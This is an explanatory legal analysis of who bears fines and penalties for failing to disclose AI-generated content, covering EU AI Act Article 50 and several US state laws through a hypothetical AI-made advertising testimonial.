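# Who should be punished for failing to disclose AI use: liability of deployers and developers of generative systems

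## What counts as failing to disclose AI use, and who could be held responsible?

People often cannot tell AI-generated text, images, sound and video from human work, and chatbots can pass for human staff. Laws in the European Union, several US states and China now require somebody to tell the audience that AI was used. Failing to disclose AI use means leaving out a notice, label or technical signal that one of these laws requires, or putting it where nobody will find it. The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission justifies them by the risk of fraud, impersonation, consumer deception and manipulation at scale.

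Many uses of AI need no disclosure. The Dutch advertising association VIA Nederland wants agencies to label a commercial with generated people who could pass for real actors, but not one where AI only adjusted the colour or lighting, according to PPC Land's *Dutch trade body maps 4 AI disclosure triggers for ad agencies*. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a chatbot needs no notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine. Where disclosure is needed, a notice that is hard to find can be inadequate. VIA Nederland warns that a mention buried in the terms and conditions does not count, and an AI notice in a banner's tiny footer text is no better than a label in the website's source code, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in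 advertising*.

*Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024) reports on two workshops in which 16 researchers, designers and engineers raised 149 questions about the draft EU rules. Among other things, they asked when the law should punish users for a missing disclosure and when it should punish providers. The draft's Article 52 is now Article 50, and "users" are now called "deployers".

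### The companies between the model and the viewer

An AI-made advertisement usually passes through several companies before anyone sees it. A developer builds a generative model or system and supplies it to others. An integrator builds a product, such as a video editor with a "generate" button, on another company's model and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is a business, public body or professional that uses the system under its own authority, for example to make the advertisement. A platform, such as a social network, then shows the advertisement to the audience.

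Legal and academic texts use other names for some of these roles. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. An integrator is therefore usually the provider of its own product, even though another company trained the model inside it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the integrator the "deployer" and the business that generates the output the "user".

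The AI Act does not apply to a private person who makes a deepfake at home and posts it on social media, because that is personal use. The European Commission reads this exemption as ending once the person regularly earns money from the activity, so an influencer who makes a living from paid posts is a deployer. If an advertising company's employees use an AI system for their work, the deployer is the company rather than the employees. The same is true when freelancers or contractors run the system on the company's behalf and under its control.

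That last rule matters because businesses often buy their advertising from someone else. The Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet found Facebook advertisements for legitimate Danish companies in which AI-generated "customers" recommended services they had never used. Juul (2026) reported in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("illegal on several levels") that the companies said outside agencies had made and distributed the advertisements. Denmark's consumer council reviewed three of the cases and judged all three misleading. Whether such an advertiser is a deployer alongside its agency seems to depend on how much control it has over the agency's use of the generator. A company that directs that use has a weaker excuse than one that ordered a campaign and saw only the finished film.

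One company can also hold several roles at once. An agency that uses an existing video generator is a deployer. If it builds its own tool on top of somebody else's model, it may also become the provider of that tool, and PPC Land notes that VIA Nederland offers no clear test for when this happens. The list of signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary set of measures for complying with Article 50, gives some idea of how common the overlap is. The code has one section for providers, who mark content, and another for deployers, who label it. On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the first section and 219 of the second, but only 266 different organisations, so 56 had signed both, including the airline Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. This figure is only a rough guide to double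 roles, since companies that sell marking and detection tools may also sign the providers' section.

Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them, while the businesses that use the models may not know those limitations. They argue that putting every duty on one party would make it liable for things it can neither know nor control, though they would still give the main responsibility to the business that uses the system. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry association BSA, similarly argues that each company's duties should fit its role. BSA's members have a stake in that conclusion, and Microsoft helped fund the research by Reed and colleagues.

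The argument was also made for harder problems than disclosure, such as a bank's AI agent taking an unforeseen risk. A developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a video generator, but it can still mark every file the generator produces. An agency may not understand how the model works but still know that the woman in its advertisement is not a real person.

### Notices, labels and marks

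An interaction notice is a message telling people they are talking to an AI system. The developer or integrator can build it into the product, for example as a chatbot's first line of text or a voice assistant's first spoken sentence. A deployer that controls the web page around the chatbot can usually add one too. EU law puts the duty to give notice on the provider, and VIA Nederland advises agencies that install a ready-made chatbot for a client to find out which company in the chain has that duty.

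A visible label is a sign that people can see or hear without tools, indicating that AI made or altered the content. Anyone who handles the finished content can attach one. The generator could stamp a caption on every video it produces, the agency can add one in the edit, and the platform can show one beside the advertisement. Google introduced an AI label setting in five of its advertising products in July 2026, according to PPC Land. The deployer has an advantage over the others because it knows what the video is for. The same clip of a smiling customer could end up in a testimonial or an obvious parody, and under the EU rules the context and expected audience help determine what sort of label it needs, if any.

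A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file that lets software identify the content as AI-made. It may be metadata, a record attached to the file, which the generator can sign cryptographically so that later tampering shows. It may also be a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not notice. The company that runs the generator is best placed to add both, because it can do so when the content is created. An integrator can rely on marks from the model underlying its product, although Gleiss Lutz cautions that the integrator stays responsible for the result. For most kinds of content, the Code of Practice requires its signatories to use signed metadata and a watermark together. A deployer normally gets these marks from its tool, but it can lose or remove them.

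Unlike a label, a watermark informs viewers only if the platform or some other software reads it and shows them the result. The European Commission therefore does not let a deployer count the provider's mark as its own disclosure of a deepfake. Such marks are mainly useful to platforms, regulators, journalists and rival companies that check files.

### A testimonial by a woman who does not exist

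Suppose that an advertising agency licenses a video generator from its developer and makes a testimonial with it. A realistic woman praises a vacuum cleaner that she says she has used for a year. She does not exist. A viewer takes her for a real customer and spends €200 on the vacuum cleaner because of what she said. The advertisement carries no visible label, and the file's history can run in three ways:

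- Case A: the generator adds no machine-readable mark.
- Case B: the generator adds the mark, but the agency adds no visible label.
- Case C: the generator adds the mark, and the agency removes it before publishing.

The viewer has the same experience and loses the same €200 in each case, but the cases differ in who failed. In case A, the developer left out the mark and the agency left out the label. The agency cannot use the missing mark as an excuse, since it made the video and knew it was AI-made. In case B, the developer included the mark, but the agency still left out the label. In case C, the agency left out the label and also destroyed the evidence that would have let a platform or regulator recognise the video as AI-made.

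It does not help the agency that the woman is not a specific real person. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Gleiss Lutz reads the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) as covering people who could exist, so even a generic consumer can count if she looks real. The lighter labelling rules for artistic and satirical works do not cover a video of simulated consumers promoting a product, however experimental its style.

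A label would not have fixed the whole problem, because the woman's claim that she has used the vacuum cleaner for a year is false whether or not the viewer knows that AI made her. A vice-president of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, said in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". An agency could deceive the viewer just as well without AI by paying an actor to read the same script. The example therefore contains two wrongs, a false endorsement and a missing disclosure, and it is not obvious which of them cost the viewer the €200.

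### Sanctions and fault

The sanctions in such a case differ in who imposes them and who receives any money. A regulator imposes an administrative fine, and the state keeps it. Under the AI Act, fines for a breach of Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A court imposes a civil penalty at the request of a public authority, without a criminal conviction. New York's civil penalty for advertisements with an undisclosed "synthetic performer" is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to the text from the New York State Senate. Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the person harmed. PPC Land mentions a German court that awarded damages for AI voice cloning without consent, though the wrong there was to the person whose voice the AI copied, not to the listeners.

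Non-monetary sanctions may do more harm than fines. An authority can order a company to correct a product or take it off the market. Under the AI Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from deployers or disabling it there. For a developer, losing the EU market for a video generator could cost far more than a fine. For an advertising agency, the greater risk is an injunction, a court order to stop running the advertisement, which competitors and consumer organisations can seek.

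Private bodies have their own sanctions. A platform can close an advertiser's account without waiting for a court. *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google policy of suspending advertisers, on detection and without warning, for using AI likenesses of singers, athletes or YouTubers. The policy covers impersonation, and a label is no defence, but a platform could apply the same sanction to missing labels. Professional bodies can discipline members who break their rules. El Ali and colleagues note that the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, lets authors use generative AI on condition that they fully disclose it in the work.

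Each of these sanctions can carry a different standard of fault. If the agency bought the testimonial from a freelancer who swore that the woman was a real customer, it is still liable for the missing label under strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness or intent. Under a carelessness standard, it is liable only if a reasonable agency would have checked, perhaps by asking for the woman's name or running the file through a detector. If the law punishes only knowing breaches, the agency is not liable. New York's duty to disclose requires knowledge, since it applies only where the business has "actual knowledge" of the synthetic performer. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a video can count as a deepfake whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

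The standard matters most in case C. An agency that removes the mark to hide where the video came from acts knowingly. If its editing software drops the metadata on export and nobody checks, the agency is at most careless, though the published file lacks the mark either way. A knowledge standard spares businesses that were themselves deceived, but it also rewards businesses that deliberately avoid asking whether AI was used.

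### Punishing a breach and compensating a victim

A regulator punishes the breach itself, so it can fine the agency for the missing label even if no viewer believed the advertisement, and can set the fine high enough to discourage other agencies. Damages compensate for loss, so to recover the €200 the viewer would normally have to show that the wrong caused the purchase, and perhaps also that the vacuum cleaner was worth less than its price. Few people would go to court over €200. If 5,000 viewers each spent that much, quite possibly none would sue, even though they had spent €1 million between them.

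A law can punish a failure to disclose without compensating the viewer. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, a law firm's summary, finds no express private right to sue under the New York statute and says the state's attorney general or another authority will probably enforce it. The agency might pay its $1,000, and the viewer would receive none of it. The company that should be punished may also differ from the one that should compensate the viewer. In case B, the agency left out the label, but the €200 went to the company that sells the vacuum cleaner. That company may never have used the video generator, but it is the only one in the chain that can simply refund the money.

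## Whom does the EU AI Act fine?

Under the AI Act, the company that owed the missing disclosure pays the fine, even if other companies met their own duties. Article 50 gives some duties to providers and others to deployers, so who pays depends on which notice, label or mark is missing.

| Disclosure | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction notice, Article 50(1) | Provider | Obvious interactions; systems authorised by law for fighting crime |
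| Machine-readable mark and a way to detect it, Article 50(2) | Provider | Standard editing; insubstantial changes; crime-fighting |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | Crime-fighting |
| Visible label on a deepfake, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Crime-fighting; lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical works |
| Label on AI text about matters of public interest, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Human review plus editorial responsibility; crime-fighting |

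Article 50(5) requires all information disclosed under the article to be clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings and available by the first interaction or exposure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each duty with examples. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began to apply, but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). By 5 November, it described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

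### What providers owe

Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. It covers chatbots, voice assistants, robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings). According to the European Commission, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but financial advice, AI companions and conversations with children are likely to need reminders. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, as is a general statement that services on a website use AI.

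The Commission reads the exception for obvious interactions narrowly. Under its reading, the exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers but not a help-desk chatbot open to the public, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise when they are talking to one.

Article 50(2) requires a provider to mark what its system generates and to give people who may see the content a means of detecting the mark. A provider therefore breaches the article if nobody outside the company can read its watermark. The marking and detection together must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. "Robust" means that detection still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks, and "interoperable" means that different companies' tools work together. Providers can take the cost of a technique into account,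 but feasibility does not depend on the individual provider's resources, so a small company cannot argue that its own engineers are unable to implement a widely available technique.

To meet these standards, signatories to the Code of Practice must use signed metadata and a watermark, and offer a free detection tool. If the tool is expensive to run, the European Commission lets signatories with fewer than a million monthly users charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools interoperable, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the Code.

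Much AI output needs no mark. The European Commission exempts spelling corrections, translations, transcriptions, source code and small colour adjustments. Summaries need a mark, as do photographs whose meaning the system has changed by removing a person.

### When an integrator pays instead of the developer

The European Commission gives the example of an integrator that trains an existing generator on new data and puts it into service under its own brand. The integrator is responsible for the new system as its provider, while the original provider remains responsible for the original system. A business that builds a chatbot in-house for its own use is also a provider. If the business only integrates a finished system into its existing work without modifying it, the supplier remains the provider. Rebranding alone is less clear, and the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check whether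 selling another company's system under their own label makes them providers.

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A developer that supplies only a model therefore has no duty under Article 50 to mark its output, even if the model generates every video in the integrator's product. The Commission only encourages such developers to build marking into their models. If an integrator relies on a model's watermark that does not comply, the integrator pays the fine and can at best try to recover the money from the developer under their contract.

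The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. Only components that are not systems in themselves, such as a bare model or a software library, fall outside that article.

### What deployers owe

Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. Biometric categorisation systems use the same kind of data to sort people into groups, for example by age. Anyone who uses either kind of system professionally must tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission suggests a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age, or a pop-up before a computer game that reads the player's emotions. The notice need not explain why the system is running. It makes sense to put this duty on the deployer, since the company that wrote the software usually doesn't control the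 place where it is used.

Deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without using a tool or taking any special step. The provider's mark is not enough because people need a detector to read it, and a viewer of the vacuum-cleaner testimonial will not use one before believing the video.

The Code offers deployers a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", in versions that add "generated" or "modified". The European Commission found in user tests in several member states that the versions with an added word were significantly more noticeable and clearer. On a video, signatories must show the icon or an equivalent label at the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. For audio alone, they normally put a short spoken disclaimer at the start.

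The duty to label deepfakes covers more than fake people. According to the European Commission, a generated picture that makes a product look better than it really is can be a deepfake. An advertisement showing a real car in front of a generated landscape is not a deepfake as long as it does not mislead people about the car, and neither is a cartoonish scene of mice arguing about cheese. The deployer must consider everyone it can foresee seeing the content, including children and older people, so a video that would fool only some of them may still need a label.

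The rule for text is much narrower and applies only when a deployer publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as a summary of a town council's decision. The deployer needs no label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the text's substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum review, so a spelling check is not enough. If an AI system rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies. The rule does not cover ordinary advertising copy unless the copy makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

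### Who counts as a deployer

A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority". The European Commission interprets this to mean that the deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. The deployer does not need technical control over the system, so an agency that rents a generator over the internet is still a deployer.

This reading largely settles whether the Danish companies whose agencies made false testimonials are deployers. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding or controlling whether and how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The rule is reasonable for an advertiser that knew nothing, but it also gives advertisers a reason not to ask about AI use. A company risks becoming a deployer if it writes "use a generated customer" into its instructions, but not if it leaves that choice to the agency.

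Since employees and freelancers under the agency's control are not separate deployers, the authority fines the agency if an animator forgets the label.

Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers, so they face no fine under Article 50 for showing an unlabelled deepfake. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The largest platforms must also limit risks such as disinformation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. A platform is a deployer if it generates its own marketing images, and a provider if it offers users a generator under its own name.

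Article 2(10) of the Act exempts personal users, and the Commission sets no limit on the size of their audience. Someone who posts a realistic fake of a politician to a million followers, and earns nothing from it, therefore does not have to label it under the AI Act, though other laws may still apply. The exemption does not cover the provider, which must mark even deepfakes made for private use. That mark is the only disclosure Article 50 requires for deepfakes by private individuals.

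A deployer outside the EU must still label its content if it foresees that the content will circulate in the EU. Posting a deepfake on the open internet meets this condition. The deployer has no such duty if the content reaches the EU through channels that it could neither foresee nor control.

### When a deployer switches off a notice or removes a mark

Article 50 has no separate rule against switching off an interaction notice or removing a mark. The provider must include both, and the European Commission names no fine for a deployer that disables or removes them. Whether the deployer can still be fined depends on what else it has done.

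Article 50 may not cover a shop that switches off the AI notice in a text chatbot it has licensed. The shop is not the provider, and a chat reply is not a deepfake, because the Act's definition covers only images, sound and video. If the shop modified the chatbot and then put it into service under its own name, it may have become the provider of a new system and would then owe the notice itself. But the Commission's example of a modification is new training data, and changing one setting probably would not count. EU consumer law may still apply. A shop using a voice bot is in a weaker position, since a realistic human voice can be a deepfake that the deployer must label.

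The chatbot's provider may be at greater risk of a fine than the shop. The Commission holds providers responsible for keeping people "effectively and consistently informed" throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A provider that lets deployers switch off the notice will find it hard to argue that it designed the system to inform people. If the shop had to break into the software to remove the notice, the provider has a much better defence.

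Under the Code, signatories' terms of use or documentation must prohibit the deliberate removal of metadata marks, and signatories may not sell or promote tools for getting round marks. The European Commission accepts that signatories cannot guarantee customers' compliance and does not hold them responsible for customers' breaches. An agency that removes the metadata marks therefore breaks its contract with the provider, which could close its account, but the removal alone does not bring a fine under Article 50. If the mark disappears too easily, the authority may instead ask whether the provider's marking was robust enough.

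### How large the fine can be

Article 99 sets the same maximum for providers and deployers. For a large company, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), it is whichever is lower:

- A provider with a turnover of €10 billion: 3% is €300 million, which is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €300 million.
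- An agency with a turnover of €2 million that counts as an SME: 3% is €60,000, which is less than €15 million, so the maximum is €60,000.

At a turnover of €500 million, 3% of turnover equals €15 million. Below that turnover, a company that is not an SME still faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which can be far more than 3% of its turnover. SME status can therefore greatly reduce the maximum fine, but a small agency owned by a large advertising group may not qualify, because the EU definition takes linked companies into account.

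It is unclear whether the lower maximum fine for SMEs also applies to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to be SMEs. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, extended several of the advantages of SMEs to these companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final deal, lists proportionate penalties under Article 99 among them, but does not specify whether that includes the lower maximum. The European Commission gives the lower maximum to SMEs and says only that fines must take the interests and economic viability of small mid-caps into account. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €3 million if the lower maximum applies, or €15 million under the Commission's wording.

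These amounts are maximums. When authorities decide whether to fine a company and how much, they consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what harm followed, whether the company acted carelessly or deliberately, and how well it cooperated. They can also reduce the fine if the company followed the Code. EU institutions face a separate maximum of €750,000.

### Who enforces the rules, and since when

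National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They check products, including AI systems, against EU rules, and can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including the viewer who bought the vacuum cleaner. The European Data Protection Supervisor deals with the EU's own institutions.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has exclusive authority over a smaller set of systems. The first type is a system built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, with exceptions such as AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The second is a system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office's powers cover the providers of these systems, but cover a deployer only if it is also the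 provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

One advertisement can therefore involve two enforcers. If the developer of the video generator also trained the model inside it, the AI Office checks the mark, while a national authority checks the agency's label. If an integrator built the generator on another company's model, the national authority normally checks both. A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's remit can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections, fines and periodic penalty payments among these powers.

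Providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50's marking and detection duty. The European Commission allowed no such delay for interaction notices or deployers' labels. Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 still need no label, but AI text generated before that date on a matter of public interest needs one if the deployer publishes it on or after that date.

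In August 2026 Reed Smith reported that scrutiny of AI-made content was coming mainly from consumer and data protection authorities. The firm described enforcement of Article 50 by market surveillance authorities as still to come, and called for a clearer division of work between those authorities and the consumer and data protection authorities.

### The fine in cases A, B and C

In case A, the generator adds no mark and the agency adds no label, so the developer and the agency have both breached Article 50, and the authorities can fine each for its own failure. With the turnovers used above, the maximum is €300 million for the developer and €60,000 for the agency. However, if the generator was on the market before 2 August and the agency made the video in October 2026, only the agency was in breach, because the developer was still within its grace period. If the generator belongs to an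 integrator that relies on another company's model, the authorities can fine the integrator under Article 50, but not the company that trained the model.

In case B, the developer has added the mark, so only the agency faces a fine. The agency is not excused because the generator had no button for adding a label. The Code encourages but does not require providers to offer one, and the European Commission states that deployers are responsible for the disclosure either way.

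In case C, the agency has also removed the mark. Its maximum fine is still €60,000, because it has breached only the duty to label. The authority can treat the removal as evidence that the agency acted deliberately and raise the fine towards the maximum. If the agency had removed the mark but clearly labelled the video, it would have satisfied Article 50(4) and broken only the provider's terms of use. The Act therefore protects the label that viewers see more firmly than the mark that platforms and regulators rely on as evidence.

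The company that sells the vacuum cleaner pays no fine under Article 50 in any of the three cases if it only commissioned the advertisement. If the testimonial brought that company €1 million in sales, the agency's maximum fine would be 6% of that amount.

### Objections to the division of duties

Reed Smith, which advises businesses on these rules, notes that deployers carry the legal duty to label but increasingly expect providers to supply the tools, the information and a promise to cover their losses. The Commission encourages others to help with labelling but leaves the duty with deployers. Providers can build in a label button, and deployers can use a platform's labelling tool if its label is clear enough. This seems adequate for visible labels, since an agency that can edit a video can usually caption it. It is less adequate for a deployer that wants to preserve metadata, because preserving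 it depends on how the generator and editing software handle the file.

The firm also notes that many businesses had hoped for a narrower definition of a deepfake. A company that uses a synthetic voice with the speaker's full consent may still need a label, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The European Commission replies that a realistic person or event can deceive people whether or not the original exists and whatever the deployer intended. The Commission's argument is stronger, because the label is meant for the listener, whom the speaker's consent does not protect. The broad definition still burdens deployers, who must judge case by case whether an improved product picture or a generated background counts as a deepfake.

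The boundary between the provider's duties and the deployer's is harder to defend. A customer-service voice bot may need an interaction notice from its provider and a deepfake label from its deployer. According to Reed Smith, the guidelines do not fully explain whether one message can satisfy both duties. The Commission confirms that several duties can apply to the same system and that different companies may owe them, but this does not settle the question. One spoken sentence at the start of the call would tell the customer everything both rules are meant to convey, yet if it is missing, the authority could fine both companies for the same omission.

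Another complaint is that the Code, though voluntary, goes well beyond the wording of Article 50 in several places, according to Reed Smith, including its demands for layered marking and detection tools. The Commission answers that companies may comply by other adequate means. But it expects those that do not sign the Code to explain their methods, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure, and warns them to expect more requests for information. A large developer can absorb that work more easily than a small integrator, which may have little practical choice but to sign.

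The most serious gap concerns people who remove marks on purpose. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* considers a bad actor who strips a provider's robust mark from a deepfake and spreads the deepfake widely without a label. The law firm finds limited comfort in the Code's assumption that technical measures can keep content transparent until it reaches the viewer. The Commission relies on robust marks, on providers' terms of use that ban removing them, and on platforms that choose to preserve metadata. If a business stripped the mark, an authority can at least fine it for the missing label. If a private individual did so for personal reasons, nobody has breached Article 50, because the provider added its mark, the platform only carried the video, and the individual owed no label.

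## How do US state laws divide the penalty?

The EU AI Act covers providers and deployers in one article, with the same maximum fine for both. The United States has no general federal law on AI disclosure, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. The states have mostly written a separate law for each role. California's AI Transparency Act makes developers mark what their systems generate, while other laws in California, New York, Pennsylvania and Utah make businesses tell customers about chatbots or computer-generated performers. One advertisement shown nationwide can break several of these laws, which differ on who pays the penalty and what that company must have known.

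### What California requires of developers

The AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. On 30 September an amending law, SB 1000, rewrote much of it with immediate effect. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Act previously covered only producers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers producers of any generative system publicly accessible in California, regardless of how many people use it. An exemption that used to include television, streaming and films now applies only to services that exclusively offer video games without user-generated content.

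These developers must put a machine-readable mark, which California calls a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. Text needs no mark, and neither do minor changes such as cropping or sharpening. The final wording, published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), requires the mark to convey the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

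These requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible, which may weaken the standard considerably. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that screenshot tools, file compression and ordinary image editors can strip watermarks relatively easily. A developer whose watermark disappears in a screenshot can argue that nothing more durable was feasible. A prosecutor would then probably need evidence that rival developers' watermarks are more durable.

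Developers must also offer a free tool that lets anyone submit a file or a link to check whether that developer's system created or altered the content. The tool must show any information it finds about the content's origin, but normally no personal information. A developer can instead direct people to another company's tool if that tool can read the developer's marks.

Before SB 1000, developers also had to give users the option of adding a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply that all unlabeled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. For advertising, the group has the better argument, because viewers now depend on the deployer to add a label or on a platform to read the mark.

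AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises an earlier amendment that requires large platforms to detect information about the origin of AI-generated content and disclose it to users. The amendment also bars websites that host generative systems for download from distributing systems that break the rules. Both duties start on 1 January 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

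### How the developer's penalty grows

The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation. California's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel has to sue to collect it, and if they win, the developer also pays their legal costs. The final text keeps the rule that each day of a developer's breach is a separate violation, so a developer that supplies an unmarked video generator for 90 days would owe 90 × $5,000 = $450,000. Liability does not depend on knowledge or carelessness.

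The Act does not fully specify how to count violations. A developer that omits both the mark and the verification tool might owe $5,000 a day or $10,000. It is also unclear whether each unmarked file is a separate violation. If violations are counted only by day, a developer fined $5,000 a day would take more than eight years to accumulate a penalty of $15 million. The daily rate is the same for developers of all sizes, whereas the EU's maximum fine depends on turnover and company size.

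Until 2029, the Act does not apply to systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for someone who cannot speak. A developer that falsely claims this exemption owes $50,000 for each day of the breach, ten times the usual penalty.

### When a licensee disables the mark

Integrators often license a developer's system and can sometimes alter it. If one of them disables the mark, the amended Act sets out four steps:

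1. When it grants the licence, the developer tells the licensee about the licensee's duties under the Act.
2. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission to use the system or to send a notice of the breach.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to make the system comply or to stop using it and offering it to others. Within the same period, it must tell the developer which of these it did.
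4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the developer must report it to the attorney general.

The two periods add up to 168 hours, so an unmarked product can stay on the market for a week after the developer discovers the problem without either company missing a deadline. The Act sets no deadline for the report to the attorney general. A developer that ends the licence at step 2 does not have to report anything, so the authorities may never hear of the breach.

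The earlier rule was harsher on licensees. Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces the 2024 wording, which required a developer to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee had disabled the mark. The licensee then had to stop using the system, so an integrator that had disabled the mark by mistake could lose its whole product. Now, if the developer chooses to send a notice, the integrator can repair the system and keep using it.

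The 2024 wording imposed the $5,000 penalty only on developers, and TechInformed describes injunctions as the remedy against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence. SB 1000 also extended the penalty to any "violator", which includes licensees. However, the rule that counts each day as a separate violation covers developers, large platforms and makers of recording devices, but not licensees. An integrator that ignores a notice for 90 days might therefore owe $5,000, compared with $450,000 for a developer that omits the mark for the same time. A prosecutor could argue, though, that an integrator that offers its modified system to the public is itself a developer under the Act's broad definition.

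TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, complained that the bill made developers police their customers. It wanted an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, arguing that a developer does not know or control what those customers generate. The legislature did not add one, but the Act expressly frees developers from any duty to monitor or investigate licensees. The complaint seems overstated, since a developer is at risk only if it knows about the change and fails to act. The bigger weakness is that a developer can avoid the whole procedure by never checking what its licensees do.

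### What the states require of deployers

Five laws aimed at businesses that use AI show how much the penalty and the standard of fault vary.

| Law | Who pays | Knowledge required | Civil penalty or fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609, customer-service chatbots | Business with annual revenue above $500 million | None | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | 1 January 2027 |
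| California SB 1050, synthetic performers | Whoever creates an advertisement and causes its publication | None stated | Up to $2,500 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, synthetic performers | Business that produces or creates an advertisement for what it sells | Actual knowledge | $1,000, then $5,000 | 9 June 2026 |
| Pennsylvania Act 99, misleading AI advertisements | Advertiser | Knowing, reckless or wilful breach | Up to $3,000 | 21 December 2026 |
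| Utah, AI in consumer transactions and licensed professions | Seller or licensed professional | None | Up to $2,500 per violation | 1 May 2024 |

At the start of December 2026, only the New York and Utah laws were in force. The dates for the two California laws follow from the state's usual rule that a law signed in September takes effect the following 1 January.

### Chatbots

California's AB 1609 puts the duty to disclose on the business that uses the chatbot, whoever built it. Under the wording in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a large business must disclose that its customer-service chatbot is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The EU puts this duty on the provider, so a shop that switches off the notice in a licensed chatbot may escape a fine under Article 50. In California, that shop would pay a penalty if its revenue exceeded $500 million. A smaller shop would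 fall only under an older law against misleading people about a bot's artificial identity to sell them something.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, and the maximum penalty depends on how they count violations. If a retailer's chatbot holds 1,000 conversations without the required notice, the maximum is $5,000 if the faulty chatbot counts as one violation, but $9,995,000 if each conversation counts separately ($5,000 for the first and $10,000 for each of the other 999). The law does not specify which count applies. It excuses a business that could not comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control, and a retailer might try this defence if its supplier's software update deleted the notice.

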